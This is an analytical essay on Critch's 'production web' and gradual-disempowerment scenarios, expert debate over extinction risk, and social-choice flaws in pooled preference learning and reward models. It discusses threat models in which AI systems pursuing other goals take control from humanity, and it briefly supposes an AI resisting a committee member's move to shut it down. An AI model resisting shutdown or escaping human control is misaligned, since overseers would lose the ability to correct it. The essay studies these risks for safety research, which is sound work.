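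Critch thought the early advantage of ignoring human values could be much larger. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. A subculture that cares mainly about power arises in one of them and makes it more productive. The rival culture copies it to keep up, and the two subcultures eventually take over. Christiano asked why the power-seekers would be more productive, and why they would cooperate across borders when a firm that gives its discoveries away usually loses out. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less for their mutual benefit. This does not explain why firms that care about people could not make the same deal.

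In Critch's example, the AI systems faithfully serve the subculture's members, who do not much mind whether humanity survives. It is easier to see how aligned systems could cause a catastrophe if some of their users are indifferent to it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would intervene. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced well over a third of the world's output, and they had invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing imminent extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that everyone, including them, was about to die, and there were few enough leaders to strike a bargain. Shulman thought that reasonably effective single/single alignment would remove most of the risk.

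Critch responded that he saw at least a 10% chance of two or more cultures gradually giving up control over their technology this century until humanity went extinct against its will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. He said both estimates were well below what he would have given about three years earlier.

Another commenter proposed a flash war without serious misalignment, in which governments wrongly believe that their AI systems are good at military strategy. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats, the governments accept, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would give so much power to systems that could not forecast such a disaster. This scenario still fits Critch's claim better than the production web does, because every system is trying to help its user and no user wants the result.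 But it depends on incompetence, which may become less likely as AI improves.

The production web also assumes that businesses nearly always make the most efficient choice. One reviewer of the post pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may revolt. Either could give people time to notice what was happening.

Rohin Shah thought the story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would stop being plausible if people fixed, or greatly reduced, either one. Critch agreed, but added that he mainly objected to almost everyone worried about extinction working on alignment while almost nobody worked on cooperation. That is a reasonable argument for moving some researchers to cooperation, but not for considering alignment unhelpful.

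### Pace, difficulty and takeoff

In her comments on the November 2020 post, Kosoy had framed this choice by distinguishing the alignment of one system with one user from "social" alignment, which concerns all AI systems and society as a whole. She described three outcomes. If single-user alignment falls behind AI's capabilities, the future contains almost nothing that people value (outcome A). If it keeps up but social alignment does not, a small minority may take absolute power, or factions may go to war (outcome B). If both keep up, everyone benefits (outcome C).

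Which problem deserves more work then depends on how fast each kind of alignment will progress by default, how hard each is, whether social alignment becomes easy once the single-user problem is solved, and how bad outcome B would be for people outside the ruling minority. Critch had not settled these questions. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus. Christiano doubted that technical research would prevent outcome B, since a group that had already gained power might not want to use the new methods.

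Critch told Kosoy that unsafe RAAPs accounted for most of the probability he then assigned to human extinction caused by transformative AI. That gives his view of the relative risks but leaves her questions about pace and difficulty unanswered.

A commenter called Ofer asked whether Critch would be more optimistic about single/single research if he came to expect a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI's abilities. If one system pulled far ahead before rivals could respond, the outcome might depend on that system's alignment alone. Critch's 2021 post partly addresses this with a fast version of the production web, in which automated organisations trading in a digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories in about a year. Several systems could still compete during a fast takeoff, but the story does not show that they would.

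### Gradual disempowerment

In an interview with Filan in December 2021, Christiano described a future rather like Critch's. He expected that, if things went badly, the world would probably "gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less and less of what was happening. He compared humanity to a rich person whose instructions never lead to anything. But in his account this happens because the AI systems doing most of the work pursue other goals. He regarded many later wars and coordination failures as problems for a civilisation run largely by AI. Blaming them on AI would be like blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution, which one might or might not do.

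Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers worried about extinction would keep neglecting interactions among many people and systems for at least three to five years. Interest has since grown. David Krueger, his ARCHES co-author, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of the problem. Australia's industry department has paid for a report on the subject, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

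Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work instead, people lose this influence even if nobody intends to take it away. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

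People might remain rich for a while. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They also explain why one institution might not make up for the failure of another. If governments tax AI companies and share out the money, citizens depend on governments that no longer depend on them.

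The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", because society can drift away from human interests while each system meets its locally specified goals. This leaves room for Christiano's reply that a system that merely does its assigned task may ignore its user's loss of influence, whereas one that understood what the user wanted in the long run would warn them. Such a warning would help only if people still had the power to act on it. Most commercial preference learning aims at good performance on tasks, so the paper's point applies to it more clearly than to the more ambitious alignment Christiano has in mind.

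*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Unemployment, falling consumer demand or political unrest might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and that countries that held back would lose out to competitors. These pressures are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from history and from economic reasoning about a situation that nobody has yet seen.

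In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), one of the paper's co-authors calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and judges that complete disempowerment, whether fast or gradual, could be more likely than not. The ban would be a binding agreement of the kind the ten users need, and countries would have the same temptation to stay out of it.

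### Critch's estimates in 2024

Critch's own view became much gloomier. In October 2024, Critch, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the probability of human extinction by 2050 at about 85%. He divided it into two parts:

- a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first few systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 28 percentage points of this before 2030.
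- an additional 50% chance that humanity keeps control at first but gradually cedes the Earth to AGI, and dies out through pollution, resource depletion, war or a combination of them. He placed 80% of this between 2030 and 2040. (He gave that as 44 percentage points, though 80% of 50 is 40.)

The second part resembles the production web, but Critch now attributed it to "successionism", an attitude that accepts machines as humanity's successors. This account is more about people who are willing to let the outcome happen than about an outcome nobody wants.

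The first part, losing control of an early system, is a failure that better alignment might prevent, and it accounts for about two-fifths of his total. In 2021 he had put the chance of a takeover by a single power at 3% at most. The categories differ, so the figures do not show exactly how far he changed his mind, but by 2024 he plainly saw a large danger in individual systems as well as in their interactions. In another post, Critch argued that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity, because its effect depends on how people apply its ideas.

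Critch responded to the gradual danger by working in healthcare. He hoped that industries which look after people would keep enough economic and political power to defend human interests as AI spread, and he helped build a service that uses AI to research patients' questions and prepare them for appointments. One commenter asked how people could keep political protection once they had no economic or military power. Critch replied that they could not, so they must never lose all of that power. Another commenter thought that most people in power would oppose extinction if they saw it coming, and that AI could help them recognise the danger and agree on what to do, especially if the decline took many years.

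## Preference learning for many people at once, 2020 to 2026

Critch's single/single label for preference learning refers to the simplest case the field applies to, one person and one AI system. Chatbot companies already go beyond this case, since their reward models learn from many people's comparisons of answers. The method accepts comparisons from any number of people but treats them as if they came from one person, because it gives each answer a single score.

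Two commenters on Critch's November 2020 post argued that work he valued more than preference learning would depend on it. William_S pointed to research on fairness and to computational social choice (the study of algorithms for turning many people's preferences into one decision), which Critch had scored 7. William_S argued that people's views about fairness probably have no simple mathematical formula, so machines would have to learn them. The other commenter, Nisan, imagined an AI agent that helps two people draw up a contract within a policy set by a third. Nisan thought developers might first need to know how to make an agent do what one person wants, and suspected that a slipshod way of doing this would not be good enough.

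Critch could accept the two points without changing his score, since William_S granted that commercial incentives might produce the necessary progress anyway. But both points make it harder to treat preference learning and social choice as alternatives.

Kosoy thought it would be hard to use systems built for single users in place of one built to serve everybody. If there were only a few powerful systems, anyone who hijacked the interface to one would gain enormous power. Somebody would also have to decide by hand which instructions fairly represented the public, and the system might amplify any mistake. If everyone had their own system, people would need to use it correctly without training, and it might be too expensive.

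Christiano doubted that a system that collects and combines everyone's wishes was a likely route to a good future. He thought it would probably be undesirable to replace a state with such a system, even if the state had well-aligned AI. Critch called it a "terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people would become less able to judge whether the answers were reasonable.

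### A committee in charge of one system

ARCHES contains five research directions for several principals who share one AI system, and it often imagines them as a committee.

Two of the five build on preference learning. A system may need to model how a committee deliberates, because members change their minds as they talk and rarely have time to settle every detail. It could then fill in what they would have decided at a much longer meeting. If members still disagree, the system could look for a plan they would all accept, perhaps by giving each person's preferences a weight. Critch and Krueger add that members should not regret being honest with the system, and point to a type of auction in which honest bidders never regret their bids.

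The other three directions need more than a model of preferences. Committee members need privacy, since someone who suspects the system is dangerous may not dare to propose shutting it down if the system could find out and resist. Members who disagree about facts need help working out who is right. Each member may also want direct control over part of the system, for instance through a password required to run it.

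These aims can conflict. Privacy makes deliberation harder to model, and a good model of deliberation would help anyone who wanted to manipulate the committee. A member who can shut down a system that society depends on can also threaten to do so.

### How a pooled reward model picks a winner

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the same question. Fifty-one rank A over B over C, and the other 49 rank B over C over A. Developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair and fit one reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

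| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

The model ranks B first, although a majority thinks A is the best answer. No set of scores can reproduce all three pairs of percentages. A is almost level with both B and C, so B and C should have similar scores, yet everybody prefers B to C. The best fit predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do.

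Training converges to scores at which each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

The Borda count, an old voting rule, gives the same order. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. B gets 149 points, A 102 and C 49, and dividing by the maximum of 200 gives the win rates in the table. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that pooled preference learning ranks answers by Borda count whatever the hidden reason for the disagreement. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026)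 trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

B may well be the better choice. Suppose people could rate the answers from 0 to 10. If A's supporters give A 10 and B 9, while everybody else gives B 10 and A 0, B averages about 9.5 and A only 5.1. But perhaps A's supporters give A 10 and B 1, while the others hardly care and give B 2 and A 0. A still averages 5.1, but B averages only 1.5. People would make the same comparisons in both cases, so collecting more comparisons would not show which answer is better.

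Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the missing information matters a great deal. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but could leave poorer students unable to afford college.

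B's victory also depends on C being included. If the developers leave C out, A beats B by 51 to 49, so they can change the winner by adding an answer that everybody considers worse than B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain why such effects are hard to avoid. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options must either violate at least one of a few modest conditions or make one person a dictator. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on what people think of a third. Practical voting rules usually violate that condition, in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 voters whose rankings produce a different winner under each of three well-known rules.

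Chatbots make this problem worse because they can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of near-copies in the training data can change the scores, even though that number reflects how developers sampled the answers more than what people want. One remedy is to give an answer less weight when the data contains many similar ones, but developers then have to decide what counts as similar.

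### Reasons to lie

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. If 48 of the 51 did so, B's average win rate would fall to 50.5% and A would win with 51%. That would take a lot of coordination, and paid raters may not care which answer wins, but an organised group of users might care very much.

A month after Critch's post, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020) addressed this problem by studying a robot that watches several people work, infers what each of them wants, and acts to maximise their total benefit. Each person would like the robot to favour them, so each has a reason to mislead it.

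The paper applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. If people never need to consider how others will act in a procedure, then it must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues also found an algorithm that quickly computes the best lie against a common method of learning from demonstrations, so people can't be counted on to find lying too difficult. The liar's demonstrations exaggerate how much they like or dislike something. Pranksters did something similar in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. They fed it extreme messages, and it was making racist remarks within 24 hours.

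The proposed remedy is for the robot to learn from work whose results matter to the people doing it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is a whole number from 0 to M. Lying loses them at least 1 point in their own work and gains them at most M points from the robot's later action. Honesty is therefore the better choice if they care more than M times as much about their own work as about what the robot does.

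That condition is demanding, but weaker incentives also help. In a vote among three people on three options, a person has reason to vote strategically under a third of possible preferences if only the outcome matters to them, and under a ninth if their own choice matters as much as the outcome. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been fine if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. This remedy is harder to apply to chatbot ratings, because a rater usually gains or loses nothing by choosing one answer over another.

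Another weakness of watching people work is that it reveals only their favourite options. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues designed a robot that works alongside people and rewards each of them only for choices they have not made before, so that they gradually reveal their lower preferences too. The researchers describe their test problems as fairly simple and say that preventing manipulation in general remains an open problem.

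### Keeping track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to make reward models detect disagreement. Their method learns a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that people judged the answer differently. They tested it on chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the training data did not record which criterion they had used. In one version of the method, differences between answers explained 41% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on all the comparisons, compared with 63% when it was trained only on the helpfulness data and 53% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data.

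The researchers then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, and the new model initially did so 32% of the time. The improvement came from cautious scoring. When the researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, the new model's figure fell to 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested reward models, not finished chatbots, and the disagreement in the data came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with conflicting values.

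Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments remove disagreement before training by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers and treating the minority's judgements as noise. This amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the 51/49 example, this changes the winner from B to A, because A wins both of its contests.

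Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that people would, on average, like at least as much as any other mix. In the 51/49 example, it always gives A. Mixing becomes useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Among the 23 voters described by Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Nash learning would then give B 7 times out of 11, A 3 times and C once.

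Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, no method that relies on anonymous comparisons can guarantee a much smaller worst-case loss of total welfare than Nash learning. Nash learning is still not the best method in every case, since it would choose A even if B had an average rating of 9.5 and A only 5.1.

Reward models can fail even when raters agree. A model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates every score from the same parameters. Fitting some comparisons better can therefore make it fit others worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can score one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. Later work extended the result to more complex models. These proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

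Some improvements would need only slightly better data. With one comparison from each person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish the two populations. The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel. Developers could then train several reward models for groups with different preferences and offer users a choice of answers, or adapt the chatbot to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce what people already believe.

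### Whether to combine preferences at all

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to making combined preferences the goal. People's stated preferences may be a poor guide to their welfare or to what is acceptable. A rater who picks the less harmful of two answers is applying a particular standard, not saying which answer they like best overall. People also use AI for many purposes, and a single combined preference may suit none of them.

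Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that each AI system follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the standards of a good assistant. They cite Critch's research on both sides of the argument: work on multi-principal assistance games as an example of the approach they reject, and ARCHES as one of the works that recognised its inadequacy.

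People may disagree about norms as well. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution, a list of principles for an AI system to follow, is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles. Somebody must also decide what to do when the principles conflict. If A, B and C were draft rules instead of answers, the 51/49 problem would return. In a negotiation, unlike a vote, people can give reasons, propose a fourth rule or refuse to agree. The objection is therefore stronger against treating every rating as a vote on how AI should behave than against using social choice to settle disagreements that remain after discussion.

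### Many people and many systems

Nearly all of these methods are for many people who share one system, so they do little about harm to outsiders or competition between systems. Conitzer and colleagues warn that careless methods could create conflict between groups of people, or between the AI systems that represent them, but most of their proposals concern feedback on a single model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to addressing these wider problems, since they want different norms for many different systems.

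ARCHES lists problems that arise only with several AI systems as well as several principals. Outsiders may need to check whether a company's AI is dangerous without learning all the company's secrets. Regulators would have to decide how much computing power a group can have before they inspect it. An owner might alter a system after others have agreed that it is safe. When two self-driving cars meet, each has to protect its own passenger and respect the other car, and large numbers of cars also have to avoid causing traffic jams. Kosoy thought any sufficiently capable AI might be good at this sort of coordination, but saw no guarantee of it.
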